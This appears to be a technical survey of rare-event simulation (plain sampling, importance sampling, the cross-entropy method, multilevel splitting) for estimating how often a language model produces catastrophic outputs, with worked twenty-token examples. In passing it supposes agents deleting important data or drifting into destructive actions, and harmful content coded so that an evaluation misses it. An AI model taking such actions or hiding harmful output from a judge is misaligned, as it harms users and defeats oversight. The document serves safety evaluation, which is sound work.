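# Rare-event simulation for estimating the probability of catastrophic language model outputs

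## The quantity to be estimated and why plain sampling fails

Rare-event simulation is a set of statistical methods for estimating probabilities too small to measure by running ordinary trials and counting. It was developed for problems such as the failure of highly reliable machines, overflow in telecommunication networks and large losses in finance and insurance. In *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* (2010), L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues name two main families of technique. Importance sampling draws cases from an altered distribution in which the rare outcome is common, then corrects the estimate for the change. Splitting makes copies of the simulation runs that come closest to the rare outcome and continues each copy from that point.

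In the last few years researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the models receive far more prompts in public use than in testing. A developer can test a model on a million prompts, see no catastrophic answer, and then release it to a public that sends billions of messages a day.

### The event and its probability

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it computes successive layers of internal numbers, called activations, and from the last layer it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then draws one token at random, giving each a probability proportional to exp(logit/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. As T shrinks, the token with the largest logit becomes more likely, and at T = 0 the model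 always chooses it, so the same prompt always leads to the same response.

A judge then decides whether the output counts as harmful. The judge may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. The event is the set of outputs that the judge marks as harmful. We want to estimate p = P(event), the probability that the target model, meaning the unmodified model, produces an output in this set. A judge's mistakes change the event and therefore p, but the arithmetic of sampling stays the same.

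In classical applications, the rare event is usually defined by a quantity passing a threshold, such as the length of a queue. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that harmful behaviour by a language model often has no such natural scale. For example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) either deleted important data or did not.

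We have to estimate p from samples because there are too many possible responses to compute it exactly. The probability of any single response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but an exact calculation would require summing the probabilities of all the responses in the event. Even GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model by present standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Yang and colleagues put the number of possible ten-token sequences at about 10⁴⁷.

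### Random inputs and random responses

Chance can enter through the prompt or through the response, and results for one do not automatically carry over to the other.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, put all of it in the prompt. They run the model M at temperature 0, so a prompt x fully determines the output M(x), and a yes-or-no property C of that output is either 1 or 0. They draw x from an input distribution D and ask for

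p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

In their experiments, the property is that one particular token has the largest logit. One run of the model shows whether this holds for a given prompt. It is harder to estimate the probability that it holds for a prompt drawn from D.

Yang and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the prompt x fixed, whether harmless or hostile, and let the model draw its response y token by token. With Φ(y) = 1 when the response belongs to the event and 0 otherwise, they ask for

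p = E[Φ(y)], with y drawn from the model's responses to x.

Here each prompt has its own failure probability, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and running the model once gives very little information about it.

A deployed service has both sources of chance, and its overall p is the average over prompts of the failure probability at each prompt. This average doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. A service that always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others has p = 10⁻⁶, and so does a service that fails on every prompt with probability one in a million. An attacker who finds a bad prompt for the first service can get a harmful answer whenever he likes. The second service has no prompt that is worse than the others, so he can only keep asking.

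Sampling responses and sampling prompts also differ in practice, because a method that samples from an altered distribution requires the probability of each sample under the original one. For a response, this is the product of the target model's token probabilities. For a prompt, researchers have to specify D, and no one has a formula for what the public types. Wu and Hilton use distributions in which every token is independent of the others, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters or of English words. They also stress that inputs which are very rare under D can become much more common when the distribution shifts, especially when people look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An estimate of p for random inputs is therefore relevant only to the extent that D resembles the prompts the model will receive.

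### The error of plain sampling

Plain sampling, which statisticians call naive Monte Carlo, is the obvious procedure. Draw N independent cases from the real distribution, let the judge mark each one, and take the share that falls in the event. To find the error, let I = 1 for a case in the event and I = 0 for any other. The mean of I is p. Since I² = I, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent cases divides the variance by N, so the estimate has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by the true probability gives the relative error:

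relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)), which for small p is close to 1/√(Np).

For a rare event, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of hits. A hundred expected hits give a relative error of 10%, and halving that error takes four hundred. If p = 10⁻⁹, a hundred expected hits require about 10¹¹ draws. A cluster that generated and judged a thousand responses every second would need a little over three years.

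With a realistic budget, plain sampling can't produce an estimate close to the true probability. If p is again 10⁻⁹ and we take a million draws, about 999 runs in 1,000 have no hits and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others have exactly one hit and give an estimate of 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times too high. Wu and Hilton also note that once p is far below 1/N, the sample mean is almost always 0, so it can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

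A run with no hits still puts an upper bound on the probability. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no hit in N independent draws is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which for large N is very nearly −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. Any larger p would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time, so 3/N is a 95% upper bound, and N draws with no hits support no tighter one. The textbook confidence interval is useless here because it relies on the sample variance, which is zero when every case has the same outcome, so the interval has zero width around zero.

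The usefulness of a bound of 3/N depends on how often people use the model. ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to a study that the Harvard Gazette (2025) reported. Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026), an Arabic summary of a New York Post article, gives a second-hand figure of about 3 billion for September 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives no daily total, but its count of more than 1 billion users is at least consistent with some growth since the July 2025 figure.

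Suppose a service handles 3 billion messages a day, each an independent draw from the distribution that the developer tested. Real traffic is not like that, but the orders of magnitude are instructive. A million test cases without a hit are consistent with a p of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which would mean 9,000 harmful responses a day. The 10¹¹ draws needed to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ equal about 33 days of the service's entire traffic.

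| True probability p | Draws for 10% relative error | Draws without a hit that lower the 95% bound to p | Expected events a day at 3 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 3 thousand | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 3 million | 3 thousand |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 3 billion | 3 |

Showing that an event's probability is below some limit takes about one-thirtieth as many samples as estimating that probability to within 10%. For a limit of 10⁻⁹, even the smaller sample is a full day of the service's traffic, and a judge has to read every response.

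### What counts as a good estimator

Rare-event methods replace the yes-or-no indicator I with a random quantity Y that has the same mean and, if the method works well, a much smaller spread. An estimator is unbiased when its mean is exactly p, but any single estimate can still be far from p. Plain sampling is unbiased for every N, even for a million draws at p = 10⁻⁹, where most estimates are zero and an occasional one is a thousand times too high. These estimates average to p only over endless repetitions, which are impossible in practice, so an estimator's spread matters at least as much as its mean.

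L'Ecuyer and colleagues compare spreads over a series of problems in which a rarity parameter ε shrinks towards 0 and the probability γ(ε) shrinks with it. For each ε, an estimator Y(ε) has mean γ(ε) and standard deviation σ(ε). The estimator has *bounded relative error* if σ(ε)/γ(ε) stays below some fixed constant as ε goes to 0. The number of draws needed for a given relative precision then stays bounded, however rare the event becomes. Plain sampling lacks this property because the relative variance of a single draw is about 1/γ(ε), which grows without limit.

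*Logarithmic efficiency* asks for less. It requires that

ln E[Y(ε)²] / (2 ln γ(ε)) → 1 as ε → 0.

The second moment E[Y²] is always at least γ², the square of the mean. Logarithmic efficiency means that, when γ shrinks exponentially, the second moment goes to zero at the same exponential rate as γ², as Ridder and Tuffin (2012) also explain. For plain sampling Y² = Y, so the second moment is γ and the ratio log E[Y²] / log γ² stays at 1/2.

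L'Ecuyer and colleagues give an example that can meet the weaker standard, logarithmic efficiency, but fail the stricter one. Let γ = exp(−η/ε) for some constant η > 0, and let the estimator's variance be γ² times a polynomial in 1/ε. If the polynomial grows as ε shrinks, so does the relative error, and the estimator fails the stricter standard. It still meets the weaker one because the number of draws it needs grows only polynomially while the event becomes exponentially rarer. L'Ecuyer and colleagues note that the best estimators available in queueing and finance often reach only logarithmic efficiency. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, say that even this is hard to achieve in practice, so they study how importance sampling behaves when its altered distribution is not the best one.

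Neither standard accounts for computing time, which matters for language models because a method may have to train a second model before it draws its first useful sample. The usual remedy is to multiply the variance by the expected computing time per draw, because doubling the total computing time roughly halves the variance. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that this too can mislead when computing time varies widely from run to run.

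The error bars can also be unreliable, because σ is unknown in practice and the experimenter has to estimate it from the same samples as p. L'Ecuyer and colleagues note that in rare-event simulation the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the mean, and that bounded relative error does not guarantee a good estimate of that variance. A confidence interval that stays reliable as the event gets rarer needs control over moments of Y higher than the second. Without that control, a method can miss the few samples that contribute most of the variance and so underestimate its error.

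### A twenty-token example

A small case with a known answer makes it possible to see what each method does. Take a response of 20 tokens. Each token is "bad" with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the event is that at least 12 of the 20 are bad. The number of bad tokens follows a binomial distribution, so

p = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 12 to k = 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 20. The sum is about 5.8 × 10⁻⁸. Plain sampling needs about 1.7 × 10⁹ draws to estimate it with a relative error of 10%, and a run of a million draws ends without a single hit 94% of the time.

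Typical responses are a poor guide to this probability. Responses contain 2 bad tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 1.34. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation gives a probability of roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ for 12 or more bad tokens, which is about 80,000 times too low.

Responses with exactly 12 bad tokens account for 93% of the event's probability. Those tokens can be arranged in 125,970 equally likely patterns, each with a probability of 4.3 × 10⁻¹³. A method that keeps sampling the same few patterns has not measured the event's probability, even if the event occurs in every sample.

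The example is easier to search than a real model because the number of bad tokens serves as a score. A response with 11 bad tokens is closer to the event than one with 3, and a search can use that difference. A judge that outputs only yes or no would return "no" for both.

The limit ε → 0 assumes a particular way of making the event rarer, and the example allows more than one. One way is to lengthen the response and keep the threshold at 60% bad tokens. With 40 tokens and at least 24 bad, p falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and it keeps falling exponentially with length. Another way is to keep 20 tokens and the threshold of 12 but make bad tokens less likely. At a probability of 0.01 per token, p is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹, and it falls as a power of that probability. The choice affects what one can prove about an estimator. L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that the two standards coincide when the probability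 and the estimator's second moment both shrink as powers of ε, whereas under exponential decay an estimator can meet the weaker standard and fail the stricter one.

A trained language model has one probability p for each event, not a sequence of probabilities that tends to zero. An experimenter can construct such a sequence, for example by lowering the temperature or lengthening the response, but different choices give different limits, and a theorem about any such sequence does not quantify the error in estimating the p that the developer wants to know.

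## Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Statisticians call the altered distribution in importance sampling the proposal. In the twenty-token example, one could raise the chance of a bad token from 0.1 to 0.6. About 60% of responses would then contain 12 or more bad tokens, and scaling down each one's contribution to correct for the change would bring the estimate back to around 5.8 × 10⁻⁸.

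### Reweighting

Let P(y) be the target model's probability of a response y, and q(y) the proposal's. With Φ(y) as the 0-or-1 indicator of the event, as before,

p = Σ P(y)Φ(y) = Σ q(y) × [P(y)/q(y)] × Φ(y),

with both sums running over all responses. The second sum is an average over responses drawn from q, so we can estimate it by sampling. The ratio w(y) = P(y)/q(y) is the importance weight, and the estimate from N draws is the mean of w(y)Φ(y). A harmful response that the proposal produces a thousand times too often counts as a thousandth of a hit.

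For any fixed q, the estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every response the target model can produce within the event. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out the responses q can't produce, and Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) point out in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* that this bias does not shrink as the sample grows. A language model gives every token some positive probability, so a language model used as the proposal meets this condition in theory. In practice, it can fail to meet it if the text-generation software discards unlikely tokens.

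The best possible proposal is

q*(y) = P(y)Φ(y)/p,

which is the target model's own distribution restricted to the event. Every draw from q* is a hit with weight exactly p, so a single draw gives the answer with no error. Nobody can use it, because the formula contains the unknown p, but it shows what a good proposal looks like. Yang and colleagues stress that q* multiplies the probability of every response in the event by the same factor, 1/p, and so preserves their relative frequencies.

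In the twenty-token example, responses in the event have 12.07 bad tokens on average, so q* makes the first token bad with probability 12.07/20, or 0.604. After that, the probability depends on the prefix. It is 1 for every remaining token once eight tokens have been good, and it returns to 0.1 once twelve have been bad. A proposal that uses 0.6 at every position produces about the right average number of bad tokens, but 40% of its responses miss the event because it doesn't adjust to the prefix.

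### Two sources of variance

Let r be the probability of the event under the proposal. Inside the event, the weight equals (p/r) times the ratio of two conditional distributions: q*(y), and the proposal restricted to the event, written q(y | event). Squaring the weight, averaging and subtracting p² gives the decomposition that Yang and colleagues use:

N × Var(p̂)/p² = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (q*(y)/q(y | event) − 1)² over responses drawn from q(y | event). It is zero only if the two distributions agree. The first term measures how rarely draws from the proposal land in the event. The second measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different responses in the event. We call the right-hand side the relative variance per sample. Dividing it by N and taking the square root gives the relative error.

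In the twenty-token example with bad-token probability 0.6, a response with k bad tokens has weight (1/6)ᵏ × 2.25²⁰⁻ᵏ. This is 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ at k = 12 and falls by a factor of 13.5 with each further bad token. The mean squared weight, counting responses outside the event as zero, is 1.64 × 10⁻¹⁴, and p² is 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁵. Their ratio is 4.86, so the relative variance is 3.86 per sample, and 386 samples give a relative error of 10%.

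| Bad-token probability in the proposal | Share of draws in the event | Event scarcity | Uneven weights | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (plain sampling) | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 0 | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| 0.4 | 5.7% | 16.7 | 7.1 | 2,380 |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 0.68 | 3.18 | 386 |
| 0.8 | 99.0% | 0.01 | 38.3 | 3,830 |
| 0.9 | 99.99% | 0.00006 | 2,445 | 245,000 |

A high hit rate is weak evidence that a proposal is good. At 0.9, almost every draw is a hit, but the proposal needs over 600 times as many samples as the one at 0.6. It mostly produces responses with 17 to 19 bad tokens, which contribute almost nothing to p. Responses with exactly 12 bad tokens make up 93% of the event's probability but appear only once in 2,800 draws.

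### Exponential tilting

The number 0.6 comes from a classical recipe called exponential tilting. Given a score S(y), the tilted proposal is

q(y) = P(y) exp(θS(y))/M(θ),

where M(θ) is the average of exp(θS) under the target model and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter θ controls how strongly the proposal favours high scores. The usual choice makes the average score equal to the threshold. When S counts bad tokens and the tokens are independent, tilting multiplies the odds of a bad token by exp(θ). Going from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 2 takes a factor of 13.5, and the average is then 20 × 0.6 = 12.

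Tilting works here because the weight is M(θ)exp(−θS(y)), which falls as the score rises. No response in the event can have a larger weight than those exactly at the threshold. Suppose now that the response has n tokens and that the event requires a share a of them to be bad. The largest weight in the event is then exp(−nI), with

I = a ln(a/0.1) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/0.9),

or about 0.75 for a = 0.6. The second moment of the estimator is at most the square of that, exp(−2nI). Large-deviations theory, the study of exponentially small probabilities, shows that p shrinks like exp(−nI) apart from factors that change much more slowly. The second moment therefore shrinks at the same exponential rate as p², and the tilt is logarithmically efficient.

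The relative error still grows, though slowly. In this example p is smaller than exp(−nI) by a factor of order √n, so the relative variance grows like √n. Going from 20 tokens to 40 makes the event more than four million times rarer and raises the relative variance from 3.9 to 5.8. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for systems driven by Gaussian noise. As the noise strength ε goes to zero, the relative error of the classical tilt grows like ε^(−1/4), so the number of samples needed for fixed accuracy grows like ε^(−1/2). The tilted distribution spreads its samples too widely around the event's boundary, and only a fraction of order √ε carries appreciable weight.

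These results depend on the shape of the event. It is enough for the event to have a single most likely point and to lie entirely on the far side of a flat boundary through that point. Li and colleagues warn that this condition is hard to verify in high dimensions, and that tilting towards the wrong point can do worse than plain sampling.

Tilting is also difficult for a language model because its tokens depend on one another. M(θ) is then an average over all possible responses and has no simple formula, and a sampler can't produce the tilted distribution by multiplying each token's odds by a fixed factor.

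### The cross-entropy method

When theory doesn't supply the right proposal, one can try to learn it. de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, set out a procedure that starts from a family of proposals q_v with adjustable parameters v. It looks for the member closest to q* in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(q* ‖ q_v) = average of ln(q*(y)/q_v(y)) over responses drawn from q*.

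Only q_v depends on v, so minimising this is the same as maximising the average of Φ(y) ln q_v(y) under the target model. In other words, we fit the proposal by maximum likelihood to the responses that fall in the event. At the start there are no such responses, so the method works up to the event through easier levels:

1. Take the target distribution as the first proposal.
2. Draw N responses from the current proposal and score them. Set the level at the score that the best fraction ρ of them reach, with ρ usually between 1% and 10%. If this is above the event's real threshold, use the real threshold.
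3. Refit the proposal to the responses at or above the level, counting each in proportion to its importance weight.
4. If the level is still below the real threshold, go back to step 2 with the new proposal.
5. Otherwise freeze the proposal, draw a fresh set of responses and compute the importance-sampling estimate from those alone.

The weights in step 3 direct the fit towards the *target model's* distribution above the level, whichever proposal supplied the samples. de Boer and colleagues omit them from a related algorithm for optimisation, which often ends with all its probability on one high-scoring case. That result is suitable for optimisation but useless for estimating a probability.

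For independent tokens, the refit has a closed form. If the proposal has its own probability v_j(a) for each token a at each position j, setting the derivatives to zero gives

v_j(a) = (total weight of selected responses with token a at position j)/(total weight of selected responses).

de Boer and colleagues derive the unweighted version for two outcomes, in the optimisation setting, and note that it extends to any number of them.

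In the twenty-token example, with ρ = 10% and enough samples to make random error negligible, the first level is 4 bad tokens. Target responses with at least 4 bad tokens have 4.43 on average, so the new bad-token probability is 0.22. The next two levels are 7 and 10, and refitting gives probabilities of 0.36 and 0.51. At 0.51, a quarter of the draws reach 12 bad tokens, and the last refit gives 0.604. After these four rounds, the proposal is nearly the same as the one from the tilting formula, and no round required sampling an event rarer than one draw in ten.

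de Boer and colleagues tried the method on a small network whose five links have random lengths, asking how often the shortest route is longer than 2. Five rounds of 1,000 samples brought the level from 0.575 to 2. A final 100,000 samples then gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵, with an estimated relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 10⁸ draws for the same precision and gave 1.30 × 10⁻⁵. On the computers of the time, that took over an hour and a half, against about three seconds.

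Five parameters are easy to fit, but a table of separate token probabilities for GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257, would have about a million for a response of only 20 tokens. De Boer and colleagues advise drawing more samples per round than there are parameters. With fewer samples, most tokens never appear among the selected responses at a given position, so the update sets their probability there to zero. No later round can then produce them at that position, and the final proposal may no longer cover the event. The standard precaution is to replace the old parameters with a weighted average of the old and new ones, and de Boer and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.4 to 0.9 on the new ones. Such a table also can't make one token depend on the tokens before it.

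The method also needs a score that ranks responses. If the judge only labels each response yes or no, and the first N responses are all labeled no, there is no way to choose the best fraction to keep. Researchers who have tried the cross-entropy method on language models have therefore had to supply their own score.

Freezing the proposal before the last step makes the estimate unbiased, provided that the proposal covers the event. de Boer and colleagues also cite a convergence theorem for problems with a fixed, finite number of random inputs. Under mild conditions, the method stops after finitely many rounds, and its parameters approach the best ones in the family as the sample size grows. The theorem does not guarantee that the best member of the family is good enough, and there is no general bound on the variance of the final estimate.

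A small KL divergence doesn't ensure that the estimator's variance is finite. Li and colleagues show this for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds some value z, using a normal proposal with the same mean and half the variance. The KL divergence is finite, but the weights grow so fast in the tail that the estimator's variance is infinite. In their experiments, the cross-entropy method usually kept its relative error steady as the event became rarer, but it occasionally produced very large outliers, so they plotted the median of 20 repetitions. Wang and colleagues say that the versions built for high-dimensional problems are too complex to analyze easily. Existing theory covers fixed dimension in the limit of extreme rarity. They prove an explicit error bound for their own high-dimensional method, but it requires Gaussian inputs and a smooth event boundary, which text doesn't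 have.

### How many samples a proposal needs

Variance is an awkward guide when a few enormous weights dominate it, since a typical run never meets them. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, ask instead how many samples make the estimate close to the truth in a typical run. Their answer is about exp(L), where L = D(q* ‖ q) is the same KL divergence that the cross-entropy method tries to reduce. If n = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

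E|p̂/p − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2√Pr[ln(w(Y)/p) > L + t/2],

where Y is a response drawn from q*. If n = exp(L − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1

Pr[p̂/p ≥ 1 − δ] ≤ exp(−t/2) + Pr[ln(w(Y)/p) ≤ L − t/2]/(1 − δ).

The average of ln(w(Y)/p) is L. When its values cluster tightly around L, the extra probabilities on the right are small and exp(L) acts as a threshold for the sample size. The estimate is accurate when the sample size is well above this threshold, but probably too low when it is well below, because the run has not yet sampled the responses that carry most of the event's probability.

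In the twenty-token example, exp(L) is about 4 for the proposal at 0.6 and about 1,900 for the one at 0.9. A run of 400 draws from the 0.9 proposal has an 87% chance of containing no sample with exactly 12 bad tokens, and in those runs the estimate averages 7% of the true value. The estimator is still unbiased because the remaining runs overestimate by enough, on average, to compensate.

Developers can't calculate L for a real problem, because doing so requires q*. The usual substitute is to keep sampling until the variance estimated from the samples looks small, but Chatterjee and Diaconis argue against this too. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for all problems in a broad class, at which the estimated variance will probably be below the tolerance, whether or not the estimate is close to the true value. Their bound on that sample size is extremely large,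 so the theorem is an objection in principle. The practical problem is that the estimated variance leaves out the weights of responses that weren't sampled. Effective sample size is computed from the same weights, so it has the same defect.

### Events that can happen in more than one way

Now suppose each token in the example is bad with probability 0.1, coded with probability 0.1 or ordinary with probability 0.8. The event occurs if the output has at least 12 bad tokens or at least 12 coded ones, perhaps because the judge flags the same harmful content in plain words and in cipher. A 20-token output can't meet both conditions, so p doubles to 1.16 × 10⁻⁷.

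A developer who knows only about the bad tokens raises their probability to 0.6 and reduces the other two probabilities in proportion. The coded route now has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹² under the proposal, about ten thousand times less than under the target model. With 390 samples, the estimate will be near 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, half the true value, with an estimated relative error of about 10%. With a million samples, the developer will almost certainly get the same wrong answer, with an estimated relative error of 0.2%. The true relative variance is about 2 × 10¹³ per sample, over two million times that of plain sampling, but the developer would see no sign of this unless the samples included a coded response.

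*Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) shows that tilts chosen by the classical theory can fail in this way. In some of its examples, the variance falls more slowly than that of plain sampling as the event gets rarer. In others, it rises or is infinite. In all of them, the event can occur in more than one way, but the theory bases the proposal on only the most likely one.

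This happens, for example, when the event is that the mean of n independent standard normal draws falls above a or below −2a, for some a > 0. The upper side is far more likely, so the standard tilt shifts every draw up by a. At −2a the weight is then exp(2.5na²), while the target distribution gives the region below −2a a probability of roughly exp(−2na²). The lower side therefore adds a term of order exp(0.5na²) to the second moment. This term grows as the event becomes rarer, whereas the second moment under plain sampling shrinks like exp(−0.5na²).

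A typical run still gives nearly the right answer here, because the lower side contributes a vanishing share of the event's probability. In the coded-token example, the missing route contributes half of the probability, so a typical run is badly wrong. Both estimators have very high variance, but the KL criterion distinguishes them.

The remedy is to include every route in the proposal. Glasserman and Wang's alternative estimators give explicit weight to the less likely paths. Chan and Lai address the counterexamples with mixtures of tilted distributions in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (2007). In the coded-token example, one would draw half the responses with bad tokens at 0.6 and half with coded tokens at 0.6, and compute each weight from the combined distribution. The relative variance is then at most 3.9, as good as in the original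 problem. This requires knowing that the coded route exists, and with free text no one has a complete list of the ways a response can be harmful.

### Long responses

The weight of a response is the product of one ratio per token,

w(y) = Π P(next token | prefix)/q(next token | prefix),

so small differences between the proposal and the target model accumulate. Each ratio averages 1 under the proposal. Suppose that its square averages 1.05 and that the ratios are independent. This is a mild change, about what one gets by raising a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.19. Over 50 tokens the second moment of the weight is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11. Over 1,000 tokens it is 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1.5 × 10²¹. The KL criterion is less severe but no more encouraging: for that same change in probability, exp(L) over 1,000 tokens is about 2 × 10¹³.

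These figures describe the weights of all responses, but only responses inside the event contribute to the estimate. With bad tokens at probability 0.6, the second moment of the weights over all twenty-token responses is 1.6 million, yet 386 samples are enough because the largest weights belong to responses with few bad tokens, which the judge excludes. Length becomes a problem when the proposal changes tokens that don't affect whether the event occurs. If the first 20 tokens determine whether a response is harmful and the proposal also alters the next 1,000 as above, the weights vary just as widely among responses inside the event, which multiplies the estimator's second moment by 1.5 × 10²¹.

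If the tokens that decide the outcome are known, the solution is to switch back to the target model after them, because every later likelihood ratio is then exactly 1. But an altered language model usually assigns different probabilities from the original at every token, and many harmful outcomes, such as an agent's slow drift into a destructive action, are not decided by any short stretch of text.

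## Splitting: copying the runs that come closest to the event

Splitting copies the runs that come closest to the event, without altering the distribution they come from. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris, who published it in 1951 for particle transmission problems. Particles rarely cross a thick shield, but they cross the first tenth fairly often, and the ones that do are good starting points for simulating the rest of the crossing.

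Let S be the highest score that a run attains, and choose levels l₁ < l₂ < … < l_m so that the event is exactly S ≥ l_m. Then

p = P(S ≥ l₁) × P(S ≥ l₂ | S ≥ l₁) × … × P(S ≥ l_m | S ≥ l_{m−1}).

A probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine factors of one tenth, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate each factor. The formula is exact for any score, as long as every run that ends in the event passes every level. The hard part is obtaining runs that satisfy each factor's condition. In a process that unfolds in time, we can obtain them by restarting runs from the moment they first reach a level.

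### One pass through the levels

López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, set out a simple version with N particles, where a particle is one member of the population of runs:

1. Start N runs from the beginning and continue each until it reaches the first level or ends.
2. Save the complete state of each successful run at the moment it reaches the level, and record the fraction that succeeded.
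3. Draw N times from the saved states, with replacement, and continue each copy with fresh random numbers until it reaches the next level or ends.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last level.
5. Multiply the recorded fractions.

Splitting requires a simulator that can stop and resume, and whose future after a restart depends only on the saved state and new randomness. A language model sampled at a temperature above 0 meets both conditions, with the prefix (the text so far, including the prompt) as the state. At temperature 0, copying a run would be useless because every copy would continue identically.

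If no run reaches the next level, one factor is zero, so the whole product is zero. This is a zero estimate, meaning an estimate of exactly zero because no run reached the event.

When the samples at each level are independent draws from the right conditional distribution, the relative variance is approximately

Σ (1 − p_k)/(p_k N),

where p_k is the conditional probability at level k. For p = 10⁻⁹, a single level gives 10⁹/N, which is plain sampling. Three levels with probabilities of 1/1,000 give about 3,000/N, and nine with probabilities of 1/10 give 81/N.

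### Fixed splitting, fixed effort and RESTART

The procedure above is called fixed effort because it starts the same number of runs at every level. Fixed splitting instead makes a set number of copies, c, of every run that reaches a level. The estimate is the number of runs that end in the event, divided by the number of original runs and by c once for each level at which copying took place. It is unbiased, but the number of runs can grow or shrink quickly. With ten copies and a conditional probability of 0.2, it doubles on average at every level and is 256 times larger after eight. With a probability of 0.05, it halves on average at every level, and soon no runs are left. Gupta and Juneja (2026), in *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation*, cite a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and others that recommends keeping the expected number of runs stable, which requires a good guess at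 the probabilities in advance.

Copies often drift back towards ordinary behaviour, and simulating them to the end takes time. RESTART reduces this waste by merging split runs again when they fall below a certain level, as Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) explain in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*. Merging would save no time in the twenty-token example, because the number of bad tokens in a response never falls.

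Fixed effort avoids both explosion and the need to choose c, but it can run too few simulations at a difficult level. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, continues at each level until a target number of runs have succeeded, subject to a limit on total simulation effort. This stopping rule introduces a bias because it depends on the outcomes, but López describes the bias as minor and controllable with a large enough target at each level.

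### Letting the population choose the levels

For a given number of levels, the ideal variance is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal, but nobody knows those levels in advance. Adaptive multilevel splitting finds them from the scores of its own runs. It ranks the N runs by their highest score, sets the level at the k-th lowest of these scores, and removes the runs at or below it. It replaces each removed run by copying a surviving run up to the point where that run first passed the level, then continuing the copy with fresh randomness.

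With k = 1, the method is called the last-particle algorithm. Each round replaces only the worst run, so it multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. If it takes J replacements for every run to reach the event, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)^J.

In an idealised case we can work out its error exactly. Suppose that the score is continuous, so that no two runs tie, and that each replacement is an independent draw from the runs above the current level. Replace each score s by −ln P(S > s), which keeps the ranking and turns the scores into exponential variables with mean 1. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the population's lowest score climbs in independent steps that average 1/N. It has to climb from 0 to −ln p, and the number of steps J therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p. Averaging (1 − 1/N)^J and its square over that distribution gives a mean of exactly p and

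relative variance = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ −ln(p)/N.

For p = 10⁻⁹ and N = 1,000, the relative error is about 14%. The algorithm makes about 20,700 replacements on average, whereas plain sampling would need nearly 5 × 10¹⁰ draws for the same precision. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) show in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that k = 1 is the best choice for both variance and computation when N is large. Excluding the work of sorting, a relative error of ε takes about ((ln p)² − ln p)/ε² samples. At p = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 10%, that is 45,000 samples, compared with 10¹¹ for plain sampling.

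According to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), choosing the levels adaptively in this setting gives the same asymptotic variance as fixing them in advance. But the population must not be too small. With ten particles at p = 10⁻⁹, J is typically about 207, so the typical estimate is 0.9²⁰⁷, about a third of the true probability, although occasional large overestimates bring the average back to p.

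### When the adaptive estimate is unbiased

Perfect conditional sampling is rarely available. Copies share a history with their parents, and scores can tie in practice. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that the estimate is still unbiased for any score, any number of particles and any k. The theorem covers Markov chains, whose next step depends only on the current state. A language model that writes one token at a time is a Markov chain if the state is the whole prefix.

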